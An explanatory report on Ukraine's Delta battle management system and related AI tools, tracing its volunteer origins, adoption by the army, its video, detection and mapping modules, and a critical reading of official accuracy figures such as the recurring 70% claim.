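# AI-enabled battle management systems in Ukraine and European allied commands

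## What is a battle management system, and what does AI add to it?

A battle management system is software that shows friendly and enemy forces on a shared map and helps military staff plan, assign and record missions. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Battle Management Systems* page, an army expects such a system to improve its grasp of its surroundings, speed up decisions, share data and voice, including with coalition partners, and reduce friendly-fire deaths by showing where friendly troops are. The Australian project serves commanders of battle groups, which are formations of roughly a thousand soldiers. In Ukraine and NATO, much higher headquarters now use the same kind of software, and artificial intelligence (AI) supplies part of what officers there see on the screen.

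Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs Delta, a cloud system that began as a digital map built by volunteers. Soldiers now use it on phones and tablets. The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which Real Clear Defense (2026) describes as an AI-powered integration and decision support system with a live view of the battle. NATO has its own version of Maven.

### From the plotting table to the shared map

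Staffs did this work by hand long before they had computers. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, David Kirichenko compares Delta with the operations rooms of the Battle of Britain in 1940. Radar stations and the Observer Corps, whose members watched the sky, reported incoming aircraft. Neighbouring radar stations often picked up the same formation, so staff in separate filter rooms compared the overlapping reports and settled on one position. Plotters with long rods then placed counters on a large table-top map, according to the RAF Museum's *Plotting Block, Friendly Forces*, and a controller who could see the table directed fighters towards the raid.

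Controllers in the rooms could also see how recent each position was, as the RAF Museum's *Sector Room Clock (Replica)* entry explains. The clock face carried red, yellow and blue triangles, each spanning five minutes, and the plotters used markers in the matching colour.

Ground armies shared information more slowly. Each headquarters kept its own paper map, and sightings were reported to the next headquarters up by voice radio. An officer there wrote each one down, marked it on the map and passed it on when the radio net was free. The delay grew with every level. Neighbouring units learned of a sighting only if somebody thought to tell them, and the nets became congested during battle, when the reports mattered most. Transmitting could also reveal the sender's position. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *How Ukraine’s War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, recounts that many Ukrainian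 units had analogue Soviet radios or commercial walkie-talkies in the early years of the Donbas war, which began in 2014. Troops often resorted to personal phones, and Russian forces intercepted the calls, located the callers and in several documented cases shelled them.

A shared digital map replaces this chain of copies with one record that everybody opens. The idea predates the present war. Jones-Bonbrest (2012), in *U.S. Army's common operating picture tool continues to evolve*, described Command Post of the Future, an American system that already let commanders in different places work on one picture in real time. Delta extended access to frontline troops with tablets and attached more information to each marker. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, published in late 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute,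 describes the system in detail. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan for linking the sensors and weapons of all its services.) It reports that every enemy object on Delta's map comes with a classification, an image and information about its source, so an officer who doubts a marker can contact the person who reported it.

With a shared map, a general can look at a battalion's stretch of front without asking the headquarters in between, as far as Delta's permissions for that level of command allow. A wrong marker on the map also reaches everyone with access at once. On the old radio chain, a report passed through several officers on its way up, and each of them could garble it but could also query it.

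### How a fused picture comes together

A fused picture is one view of the battlefield that people and software assemble from many sources. Suppose a Russian tank is driving along a road.

A sensor detects a vehicle. The sensor may be a drone's camera, a satellite, a fixed camera or a soldier with binoculars, and each provides different information. A radar can give the vehicle's position and speed but little about its type, while a villager may know that it was a tank but have only a rough idea where it went.

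A person or a program then classifies the object and works out where it is. For a drone, the calculation uses the aircraft's position, its height and the angle of its camera. Over flat ground, the distance to the object is the height divided by the tangent of the camera's angle below the horizon. If a drone at 300 metres points its camera down at 20 degrees, the spot it is aimed at is about 820 metres ahead, and an error of one degree can shift the object's marked position by almost 50 metres.

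Next comes matching. Ten minutes later a second drone crew reports a tank two kilometres further on, and somebody has to decide whether there is one tank or two. A simple rule excludes impossible matches: two reports can refer to the same object only if

distance between them ≤ error of the first location + error of the second + (top speed × time elapsed).

A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in ten minutes, so the two reports could describe one vehicle or two. The rule cannot determine which, so an analyst needs other evidence, such as damage visible in both images or unbroken video of the vehicle. Merging reports of two different tanks leaves the commander unaware of one of them, and failing to match reports of the same tank counts it twice. According to CSIS, Ukrainian personnel enter information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, but an unknown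 number of these may be repeat sightings.

The object then appears on the map, and its entry begins to age. The arithmetic is the same as for matching. Half an hour after the last sighting, a tank may be anywhere it can reach within ten kilometres, but a trench will still be where it was. Delta's operators never delete data, which lets analysts follow the growth of a defensive line over months. But users then have to know whether a marker describes the present or the past, which the coloured counters of 1940 showed at a glance.

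None of these steps requires AI, and soldiers relied on a fused picture before AI helped to produce it. Kirichenko describes Ukrainian operators who watch live drone video and mark Russian positions on the map by hand. A second CSIS study, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, credits the volunteers who built such systems between 2014 and 2022 with using modern data and software techniques, though not machine learning. It also describes centres in eight cities that gather intelligence for their own sections of the front.

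### Where AI comes in

AI now does three jobs in and around these systems. They go wrong in different ways, and the word "AI" in an official announcement may refer to any of them.

The most established use of AI in these systems is finding objects in images. Engineers train a neural network on pictures in which people have marked the tanks, guns and trucks. Given a new video frame, the network outputs a box around each likely object, a label and a score for how strongly the image fits the label. The engineers choose the score above which a detection counts. Lowering this threshold catches more hidden vehicles but produces more false alarms. In September 2024 Ukraine's defence ministry said its detection software, Avengers, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, a figure that CSIS repeats. The figure is given without an error rate, so it doesn't show how reliable each detection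 is. Detection software saves people from watching thousands of hours of empty fields, and an officer can check a result by looking at the frame.

Language models add a second function, turning text into structured entries or shorter text. A soldier may write that two armoured vehicles passed the grain silo ten minutes ago, heading west. To put this on a map, software must extract the type, number, place, direction and time. When CSIS spoke to Delta's developers in 2024, they were still planning to extract such details from messages and show them as map objects. They were also working on a Ukrainian-language assistant, similar to ChatGPT, for technical support questions. The typical risk is that the model adds a detail that wasn't in the original or leaves a "probably" out of a summary. An officer can still catch both errors by reading the original message, if the system keeps it and there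 is time.

The most ambitious job is recommending courses of action, which are complete proposals for which unit should do what, when and by which route. The best public figures come from the US Air Force, which ran three experiments in 2025 under the name DASH, all on simulated problems. In the second, officers asked for plans to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per plan. Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle faults, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, though the developers had had only two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, called for a human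 to check the plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future".

The software did much better in the third experiment, which included British and Canadian operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's account from the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved, reports that the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

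The 97% figure is for the best-performing tool, but it is compared with typical human work. The test may also have been unusual, since trained operators failed half the time. The most important limitation is that the simulation did not fully include weather, where the second experiment had exposed errors. The organisers added its effects by hand, as closed airfields or delays. The result is good evidence that software can search through many combinations of aircraft, fuel and routes faster than a staff can, but weak evidence about a real campaign. Probably the fairest description of the outputs came from one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who called some of them "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

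A recommended plan is also harder to check than a detection or a summary because there is no video frame or original message to compare it with. The officer has to think the plan through, and the more time the machine saves, the more tempting it is to skip this.

All three jobs can count as decision support, in which software informs or recommends but a human keeps the authority to decide. In November 2024, CSIS judged that AI in Ukraine's forces had a mainly supportive and informational role and that much of it was still experimental.

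### The levels of command

How much a battle management system and its AI matter depends on the level of command using them. A Ukrainian battalion has several hundred soldiers, and a brigade combines several battalions with artillery, drones and supply. In 2022 the brigade was the largest operational unit, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine’s Military Transitioning to Corps-Based Command Structure*. Since 2025 the army has placed corps above the brigades. A corps is a permanent headquarters, and brigade commanders report directly to its commander, according to the Kyiv Independent.

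The reform took effect slowly. In August 2025 MilitaryLand's *Defense Forces hierarchy under Corps system* (2025) noted that the new corps were still commanding whichever units were in their sector, because the fighting prevented a proper rotation. Militarnyi's *Already Carrying Out Tasks* summarised an interview in which Major General Andrii Hnatov, the Chief of the General Staff, declared the transition complete but acknowledged "nuances" in staffing and training. MilitaryLand's *The Command Disbands All Operational Groups* (2025) listed five temporary task forces in the layer between the corps and the top command in October 2025: West, North, South, East and Kursk.

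The General Staff and the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces are above them. The president is at the top as Supreme Commander-in-Chief and chairs his own headquarters, the Stavka, where political and military leaders meet.

NATO's formal structure is similar but works differently, because most of the troops belong to member states, which assign them to the alliance for particular tasks. NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* page describes the permanent headquarters. The North Atlantic Council, made up of the member governments, holds political authority, and the Military Committee advises it. SHAPE, near Mons in Belgium, plans and runs all alliance operations under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. Three joint force commands, at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk in Virginia, must each be able to manage a major operation. Separate land, maritime and air commands support them but report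 directly to SHAPE.

| Level | Ukraine | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Political leadership | President, with the Stavka | North Atlantic Council |
| Strategic | Commander-in-Chief and General Staff | SHAPE |
| Operational | Task forces, corps | Joint force commands |
| Tactical | Brigades, battalions | Land, maritime and air commands; national units |

The rows match only roughly. A Ukrainian corps directs brigades in daily combat on one stretch of front, while a joint force command prepares for operations across a whole region.

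### Access, briefing and decision

At any of these levels, saying a commander "uses" a system can mean three things. The commander may have an account and permission to open the map. Staff may show the commander the system's picture in a briefing. Or the commander may base a decision on that picture, so that a different one would have led to a different order.

Having access to a battle management system, being briefed from it and basing decisions on it do not always go together. A president may see a Delta screenshot on a slide every morning without ever having logged in, and a general may have had an account for two years and still decide by telephone. Each also requires different evidence. An order or a list of permissions proves access, while proving a briefing takes a participant's account or a photograph of the room. To show that a decision rested on the map, somebody has to describe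 what the commander saw, what the alternatives were and why one was chosen, and armies at war seldom publish such accounts.

Most public statements about Delta concern who has access to it. *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence when Delta was ordered into use everywhere, says that commanders at all levels use it. *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24*, from NCIA, the agency that runs NATO's communications, likewise describes a system for "commands at all levels". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that users range from frontline soldiers to top commanders, but it quotes the CSIS paper in the same passage, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

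The Stavka, Ukraine's highest military body, decided to give Delta to all of the country's security and defence forces, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units*. It therefore considered the software important enough to put on its agenda, but the decision does not show whether its members look at Delta's map when they decide where to send a brigade.

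## How did Ukrainian forces come to rely on Delta?

The Stavka made that decision in 2024, when Delta was about ten years old. The army had shown little interest in it for most of that time.

### Volunteers, NATO money and paper maps

Delta began with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group whose name means "aerial reconnaissance". In 2014 its members were fighting Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas and trying out drones instead of binoculars to find artillery targets. The drones found many, but Méheut and Konovalova write in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (2026) that each position reached the gunners through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the group, told them that the volunteers created Delta's shared map to avoid this delay.

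Sources differ on when Delta began. CEPA's *The Heart of War* dates the early version to 2015, and TechRadar's *Better than Palantir* gives 2014 to 2015. CSIS and The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023) both say 2016. They are probably dating different events. The Kyiv Independent's date is for development "by Ukraine's Armed Forces", which could hardly have begun much before December 2015. The volunteers had no formal army unit of their own until that month, when Marat Utyushev and members of Aerorozvidka organised military unit A2724, according to dev.ua's *The head of the Innovation Center*.

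Utyushev was a career soldier who had left the army in 2009, gone into IT and returned when the war began. His unit built video surveillance along the whole line of contact in the Donbas. After unchecked user entries began to pile up on the map, the developers fed it satellite intelligence and data from about 350 cameras.

According to Honchar, NATO financed the work, hoping to draw Ukraine towards the alliance's doctrine of rapid coordination between forces. The army nevertheless largely kept to paper maps and radios for years, probably partly because of the Soviet habit of passing information up to headquarters rather than across to neighbouring units. On a shared map, a brigade's neighbours and superiors can see what it has reported and when, which some commanders do not welcome.

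In January 2021 the military leadership disbanded A2724. Its specialists scattered and development stopped for a time. Later that year the Ministry of Defence set up a Centre for Innovation and Defence Technology Development, headed by Utyushev, and the work resumed there.

Delta also competed with Dzvin, another automated command system, for the approval of the same military establishment. Utyushev argued that Dzvin did not suit modern combat because its procedures followed outdated requirements for updating battlefield information. If he was right, the flaw was serious, because a map could meet those requirements and still lead drone operators to positions the enemy had already left. But Utyushev was running the rival project, so his assessment is hardly neutral.

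When Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, Delta had only about 50 registered users, despite foreign backing, hundreds of cameras and several years of development. The army already had a way of working and had not been persuaded to change it.

### The defence of Kyiv

TechRadar reports that widespread communication failures disrupted the military's conventional channels on the first night of the invasion, between 23 and 24 February. Russian columns were heading for the capital, and Ukrainian forces needed to locate them.

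The army called in Honchar to help find the Russians' weak points. From a headquarters inside the nearly encircled city, he used Delta to combine incoming intelligence into a live picture of the Russian advance. Some of the intelligence came from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses. Honchar told Méheut and Konovalova that within days, Ukrainian troops were attacking the weak points and forcing the Russians to pull back.

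Honchar's story is unusual among public accounts of Delta because it links the map to a decision about where to attack. But he helped create the software, so he is describing his own success, and he could not know what the same troops would have done with paper maps and good scouts.

He is also quoted as saying that almost every unit in the battles for Kyiv used Delta. The quotation comes from the Wall Street Journal and is repeated in a summary of earlier coverage in Tyshchenko (2023), *Ukraine's Defence Forces to introduce Delta system which gives advantage over occupiers*. The claim seems inconsistent with 50 registered users, but both could be true. TechRadar reports that the number of users rose from several dozen to thousands within the first month, with about 800 drone crews coordinating their work through the platform. The fighting around Kyiv lasted about five weeks, so a unit could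 have started it without Delta and had an account by the end. He may also have counted battalions in which only one officer had a login, or which received targets by phone from someone who did.

By a cautious estimate, the number of Delta users grew at least fortyfold in a month. No one was ordered to join, and the government didn't formally approve the system until almost a year later. The users had an urgent need, and their usual channels were failing. The growth is good evidence that soldiers found Delta useful in an emergency, but not that they would have chosen it over a working alternative.

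Official accounts soon credited Delta with a role in other successes besides Kyiv. Utyushev said that the Neptune missile system was connected to Delta and that the platform supported planning for the sinking of the cruiser Moskva in April 2022. After he was dismissed in February 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Ministry dismisses Utiushev, head of key digital weapon development* (Volokita, 2025) quoted his list of the battles in which Delta had played a part: Kyiv, Kharkiv, Kherson, Snake Island and the strikes on Russian ships in the Black Sea. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence listed much the same battles when it ordered Delta into use at all levels. Neither list describes what any commander saw on the map before giving an order, so the second adds little to the first.

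Full-time staffing and frequent software updates between the famous battles may have mattered more for trust in Delta than the battles themselves. Shephard Media's *Ukraine taps into its citizens for ISTAR information* reports that Aerorozvidka launched a network of situational centres after the invasion. These gave the map a full-time staff. CSIS counts more than 40 new features in 2022 and, citing lead developer Artem Martynenko, over 30 software releases. A drone crew that reported a fault could hope for a fix within weeks.

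The developers also had to make Delta work for soldiers who had recently been civilians. According to Frag Out! Magazine, mobilised soldiers were about 40 years old on average and did not necessarily have much experience with digital systems. The ministry's team offered them extensive technical support and used their feedback to make quick changes. CSIS also describes mobile training teams that travelled between units to keep users' skills current. The army had ignored the software for years and was unlikely to adopt it without this support.

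### Servers abroad

The more basic problem for Delta's developers in February 2022 was keeping the system running. Advancing Russian forces threatened the buildings where Ukraine stored sensitive military information. Around the start of the invasion, Utyushev's team moved Delta's data to cloud servers abroad, where missiles could not reach it.

Legal approval followed about a year later, on 4 February 2023, when the government acted on a proposal from Defence Minister Oleksii Reznikov and approved Delta for the Defence Forces. It also authorised hosting the system in a cloud outside Ukraine, with the stated purpose of protecting it from Russian missiles and cyberattacks. Foreign hosting protects well against missiles but less well against stolen passwords. In December 2022, attackers had already sent Delta users phishing messages that carried data-stealing malware.

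Because Delta's map is stored abroad, using it at the front depends on an internet connection, and CSIS notes that users struggle where access is limited. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has eased this problem.

Delta's dependence on foreign suppliers complicates the common argument that it gives Ukraine sovereign control. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ukraine entered the full-scale war without its own software for real-time intelligence and accepted help from private technology firms. It presents Delta as partly an attempt to keep sovereign control. Ukraine does control the software, including who gets an account and what the next version does. But the data sits on foreign servers, and many soldiers reach it through a foreign company's satellites. If a supplier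 withdrew either one, soldiers could lose access to Delta even though Ukraine owns the software.

### From permission to order

The government announced Delta's introduction across the forces in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each time with a slightly stronger legal basis.

The 2023 resolution gave the system official standing. In the same year, by CSIS's account, the ministry's innovation centre took over Delta from Aerorozvidka. Utyushev had led the centre since 2021 and the government was already describing Delta as the centre's creation, which made the handover less abrupt. State ownership brought slower hiring and more regulations, but CSIS judged that development still went considerably faster than when the volunteers ran Delta alone.

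Utyushev was less satisfied and maintained that Delta lacked adequate support until 2024, which suggests that the first resolution changed official documents more than army practice.

The ministry announced the Stavka's decision in August 2024. According to CSIS, it covered the National Guard, the border guards and the National Police as well as the armed forces. A security audit had made the decision possible. 112.ua reported that Delta met current requirements for protecting information and could therefore officially become part of the army's combat processes. This approval mattered to cautious commanders because, without it, an officer who entered his unit's positions was trusting them to uncertified software on servers in another country, and he might have to answer for any leak.

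Rustem Umerov, the defence minister at the time, justified the decision by saying that Delta had helped destroy more than $15 billion worth of Russian equipment. The figure is a poor measure of what Delta added, because artillery and drones would have destroyed some of that equipment without it.

Six months later the ministry dismissed Utyushev. Volokita cites Forbes Ukraine sources who linked the dismissal to the arrival of a new deputy minister, Valerii Churkin, and to possible disagreement about how Delta should develop, though Churkin had not publicly expressed dissatisfaction. The loss of one unit had halted development in 2021, but this time Utyushev's deputy Martynenko, who had been leading the programming, took over the centre. Within six months the ministry had extended Delta's role again.

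On 6 August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, by then defence minister, announced that he had signed an order to implement Delta at all levels. He called it "the only source for all data exchange" across the armed forces, Rozouvan reported for the defence publisher Janes in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*. Rozouvan wrote that it was unclear when Delta would be fully integrated or whether it would become the main command system. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* also found no timeline, and noted that nobody had settled how to fit the system into armoured vehicles. Crews would probably get a tablet or smartphone with Delta already installed.

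### Kropyva and the gunners

Even then, Ukrainian forces also used Kropyva ("nettle"), another mapping program that soldiers run on tablets. It first became popular with artillery units. A ministry survey cited by CSIS in late 2024 placed both Kropyva and Delta among the three most-used combat systems in the Ukrainian military, and in August 2025 Rozouvan still described Kropyva as popular.

Gunners probably kept using Kropyva because it suited their job. They already know roughly what the enemy is doing and need to know how to aim. Kropyva calculates firing data from the positions of the gun and the target, and it can use maps stored on the tablet when the internet fails. Delta was better for finding targets and sharing information about them. In late 2024 its developers were still building software to manage a full artillery engagement, from first sighting to confirmation that the target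 was destroyed. A crew that already knew Kropyva and trusted its figures had little to gain by switching.

Delta and Kropyva share data, although CSIS says they are not fully integrated. Shmyhal's phrase about a single source for data exchange allows crews to use both, since they can take a target from Delta and still calculate the shot in Kropyva. Whether the order eventually forces gunners to stop using Kropyva depends on how strictly the ministry interprets it.

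### Usefulness, orders and rewards

The most recent count, which TechRadar attributes to the BBC, is "more than 200,000" users. In August 2024, UNN's *The Ministry of Defense plans to increase Delta users to 100 thousand* reported that figure as the ministry's goal for the next stage, so Delta must have had fewer than 100,000 users then, and the number has at least doubled since. Utyushev said the number of users grew fourfold during 2024. If Delta ended that year near the ministry's target, it began the year with about 25,000 users.

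These are counts of accounts, which can understate or overstate how many people use Delta. One screen in a bunker serves everybody in the room, but a soldier may register during training and never log in again. Utyushev compared Delta to Excel: "everyone knows it, and many use it."

The best evidence of how much of the growth came from orders is a progress report that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine published two months after Shmyhal's announcement. *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* gives a 30% rise in the average monthly number of new users and a rise of nearly 10% in the number of units using the system. If 1,000 people had been joining each month, 1,300 now did, which is a modest change in a system with a six-figure membership. The increase in units is more informative, because it means that about ten of every eleven units on Delta that autumn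 had been using it before the order. Some of the rest may have been newly formed, since the army was creating its corps at the time.

So the 2025 order mostly confirmed what units were already doing. The effect of the 2024 decision is harder to isolate, because Utyushev's figure of fourfold growth covers months both before and after it. Usefulness and official approval also seem to have worked together, since approval made it safer for a hesitant officer to adopt a tool that his neighbours already found useful. Each neighbour who joined gave him another reason to adopt it, because a shared map is much less useful with gaps in it.

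Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине*, a Russian-language article on the digital side of the war, describes a shop inside Delta where units exchange electronic points for drones, jamming equipment and radios. TechRadar links the points to drone strikes and mining. A unit short of drones therefore has a material reason to use Delta, regardless of what its commander thinks of the map.

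Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports that troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026 and were adding over 8 million objects to the map each month. That is more than ten times the monthly figure CSIS gave in late 2024, though the newer count may include other kinds of entry. Millions of entries a month would be hard to produce just by ordering troops to open accounts, so people are clearly working in Delta every day. The commander of one assault regiment, call sign Pyrotechnician, told Méheut and Konovalova that he remembered the long radio exchanges, and that he now opens the map and sees "who is where and doing what". Other units may log their strikes mainly to earn the next batch of drones, and the totals do not distinguish between these reasons for using Delta.

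## How does Delta turn a drone's video into a target on the map?

For their August 2026 New York Times article, Méheut and Konovalova visited the First Separate Assault Regiment, commanded by Pyrotechnician, at its underground command post on the eastern front. While they watched, the regiment spotted a Russian soldier and tried to kill him, using Delta to pass information from each step to the next.

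Dozens of screens in the bunker showed live drone video overlaid with coloured frames. Green frames marked Russian equipment, blue ones marked Ukrainian forces, and orange meant the two were hard to tell apart. One frame turned red because a Russian soldier was running beside a line of trees. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates into a computer, and a diamond-shaped marker appeared on the map, where every unit in the area could see it. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the strike's location and a video of it to drone teams in two other units. Méheut and Konovalova don't report what happened to the soldier.

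They don't name the Delta modules on the screens either. Other descriptions of the system make it fairly clear which module does each job and which steps still depend on a person.

### The video reaches the bunker

Vezha ("tower") is the module that streams drone video to command posts. The 411th Separate Battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces built it, according to CSIS, and the ministry's innovation centre improved it and connected it to Delta in 2024. Delta already had a streaming tool, Delta Tube, in which the owner of a stream decides who may watch. Vezha also lets the drone crew, the gunners and the officers at headquarters talk while they watch and agree on what they are looking at.

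With its own platform, the army also doesn't have to rely on outside video services. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*, Russian troops still used such services, which their providers or the Russian authorities often blocked.

In late 2024 CSIS wrote that Ukrainian forces used Vezha to analyse video from hundreds of drones and identify more than 4,000 objects a day. The number of streams has since grown far beyond what people can watch attentively. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* mentions automatic detection on roughly 50,000 streams, and in August 2026 the ministry gave a figure of more than 100,000 a month.

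### The coloured frames

Avengers, the ministry's detection software, runs inside Vezha and most likely produced the frames in the bunker. The orange frames are sensible because both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and software can't always reliably label each one as Russian or Ukrainian. An orange frame leaves that decision to a person, who may recognise the markings or know that a friendly unit is using that road.

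The map uses different colours from the video. Another officer in the unit showed the reporters a Russian howitzer that appeared on the map as a red diamond, NATO's usual symbol for an enemy. Officers who use both screens have to remember that Russian equipment is green on the video and red on the map.

How well the software performs depends partly on the camera. In a 2024 interview summarised in Focus.ua's *Станет еще опаснее для врага* (2024), Artem Martynenko, then Delta's architect, said that no single model could recognise everything on every type of camera, so his team had to train specialised ones. Each new manufacturer or device also needs a model. Ukrainian units fly many kinds of drone, and a crew whose drone is new to the software may get worse results until engineers train a model for it.

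Most of the training data comes from Delta itself. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in August 2026, describes a collection of 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The ministry now lets defence companies train their own models on it through a platform called Avengers Labs. Successive frames from one flight look much alike, so the collection must contain far fewer than 5 million separate vehicles and people. Even so, few private companies could gather anything similar.

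The earliest public measure of Avengers' performance is the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's claim that it detects 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* reported the figure on 23 September 2024. The ministry's original announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, explains that the detections came from both drones and fixed cameras. NCIA later repeated the figure when Ukraine showed the system at a NATO conference, but had not measured it independently.

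Twelve thousand a week is more than 600,000 a year, so the software must have been counting many of the same vehicles repeatedly. Later announcements support this. In October 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported fewer repeated alerts about stationary objects, and its *DELTA reaches over 200,000 registered users, Minister Shmyhal reports* claimed a 30% fall in duplicate automatic detections. A lower weekly count could therefore be an improvement.

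### Seventy per cent of what?

Officials most often quote a figure of 70%. In its October 2025 progress report, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said the software was about 70% accurate "in identifying unique pieces of equipment" and took 2.2 seconds on average to make a detection. Haladei (2025), in *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit*, worded this differently, writing that the system "detects 70% of Russian hardware as unique units". Kohanets wrote in *AI-Powered Battle Network* that it "identifies 70% of unique enemy equipment units".

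The Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Defence Ministry showcases DELTA system and AI platform Avengers* had already reported the number from the London Defence Conference before October. Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* attributed a similar claim to Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, around the time of the August order. The number appeared again a year later, when Avengers Labs opened.

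| Occasion | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| London Defence Conference, before October 2025 | The Odessa Journal | 70% of enemy equipment in video streams; 2.2 seconds for a single target |
| August 2025 | Scroll.media | 70% of enemy targets in video streams, within 2 seconds |
| October 2025 | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | About 70% accuracy on unique pieces of equipment; 2.2 seconds on average |
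| August 2026 | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | 70% of all enemy targets, in real time |

These claims could describe either of two standard measures:

recall = real targets found ÷ all real targets present

precision = real targets found ÷ all alerts

The 70% "accuracy" figure could mean recall or precision. Recall of 70% would mean the software misses three Russian vehicles in ten, while precision of 70% would mean three alerts in ten are wrong and leave the number of missed vehicles unknown. Recall seems more likely because most versions of the claim resemble "detects 70% of enemy equipment", which can only mean recall. The figure has also stayed steady, although the ministry said in October that its updates had "significantly reduced" false detections, which would have raised precision but need not have changed recall. However, officials may simply have kept quoting an old test.

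If 70% is the recall, an officer still doesn't know how far to trust an alert, because that depends on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose it examines 10,000 short stretches of video and a Russian vehicle is visible in 100 of them. It finds 70. If it also raises an alert on 1% of the 9,900 empty stretches, it adds 99 false alarms, and only 41% of its alerts are real. At 5%, there are 495 false alarms, and only 12% of its alerts are real. The ministry could claim 70% in either case, but officers would probably find the software useful at the 1% rate and soon learn to ignore it at the 5% rate.

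The word "unique" adds another uncertainty. A vehicle stays in view for many frames, and each one gives the software another chance. If one successful frame is enough for the vehicle to count as found, ten independent attempts with an 11% chance each would find about 70% of vehicles:

1 − (1 − 0.11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

Real frames are not independent, because a tank under a net is hard to see in all of them. The success rate per frame must therefore be higher than 11%, but it could still be well below 70%. Each extra frame also adds a chance of a false alarm.

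Nobody can count all the Russian vehicles below a drone in combat, so the engineers presumably tested the software on recordings in which people had marked the vehicles. A gun hidden too well for those people to see would not have counted as a miss, so the share the software finds of everything actually there would be lower than the official figure.

In October 2025 the 70% figure applied to equipment, and detection at night was still in development. By August 2026 it applied to "all enemy targets", and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reported that the system worked day and night. Finding 70% of all targets, including infantry in the dark, would be a great improvement in ten months, because a running man fills far fewer pixels than a tank. But the figure has stayed at exactly 70% while the task has become harder, so it may well have been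 copied from an earlier press release.

The 2.2-second figure is also ambiguous. The timing may start when a vehicle enters the picture or only when the software begins processing it, and the average presumably excludes vehicles the software never found. An attentive person watching one screen could be just as quick. The software's advantage comes when there are many screens to watch, or when the person watching is hours into a shift.

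Every version of the 70% figure comes from Ukrainian officials. Janes attributed it to the ministry, while several other outlets stated it as fact. Méheut and Konovalova's account from the bunker is independent evidence that a fighting unit uses automatic detection on live video, but they could not tell how many soldiers had crossed the screens without the software drawing a frame around them.

### From a frame to a marker

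In the bunker, the duty officer logged the soldier's position on the map, because the coloured frame did not do so automatically. Delta can also skip this manual step. Martynenko said in July 2024 that detections from fixed cameras already went straight onto the map with a photograph attached, while his team was still testing the boxes on live drone video. Fixed cameras are easier because the engineers know each one's exact position and direction, whereas a drone's position and camera angle change constantly. Manual entry takes a few seconds, but it means somebody has looked at the picture before the neighbouring units act on it.

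The map is a module called Delta Monitor, which grew out of the volunteers' original program. It opens in a web browser or on a phone, and users can filter its layers to see only certain objects, such as trenches, anti-tank barriers, drones or electronic warfare stations. They can also set alerts in Delta's messaging service for a certain zone or type of object, so a drone team responsible for that tree line could have been notified without having the map open. In late 2024 CSIS found that some units had organised all their communication around the messaging service, although it was still awkward to use and did not scale well.

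Because so many people can see a marker, a lost phone is dangerous. Ukrainian soldiers often use personal or donated devices, so Delta's developers offer an app that keeps military software in an encrypted area. The army can wipe that area remotely. Soldiers could choose whether to use the app when CSIS described it. The American military analyst Rob Lee told Radio Svoboda that even junior commanders in Ukraine can use Delta, with some limits, whereas the US Army restricts such information to fewer people for fear of leaks. He considers Ukraine's choice a compromise between security and effectiveness that has worked in its circumstances.

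People were still supplying most of the map's contents in late 2024. CSIS counted more than 600,000 enemy objects that military personnel entered each month, and a total of 4 million that they had reviewed for planning. Avengers made 12,000 detections a week, or about 52,000 a month. Even if all of them had been entered on the map, they would have made up less than a tenth of the monthly entries. The ministry's figure of 8 million objects a month for June 2026 doesn't separate human entries from software detections, so software's share could now be much larger.

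Since 2025 the ministry has also given reconnaissance units points for reporting targets more than 20 kilometres beyond the line of contact, and more points if somebody confirms a hit. The extra points encourage accurate reports, but crews still have a reason to report doubtful objects because they earn points for the report alone.

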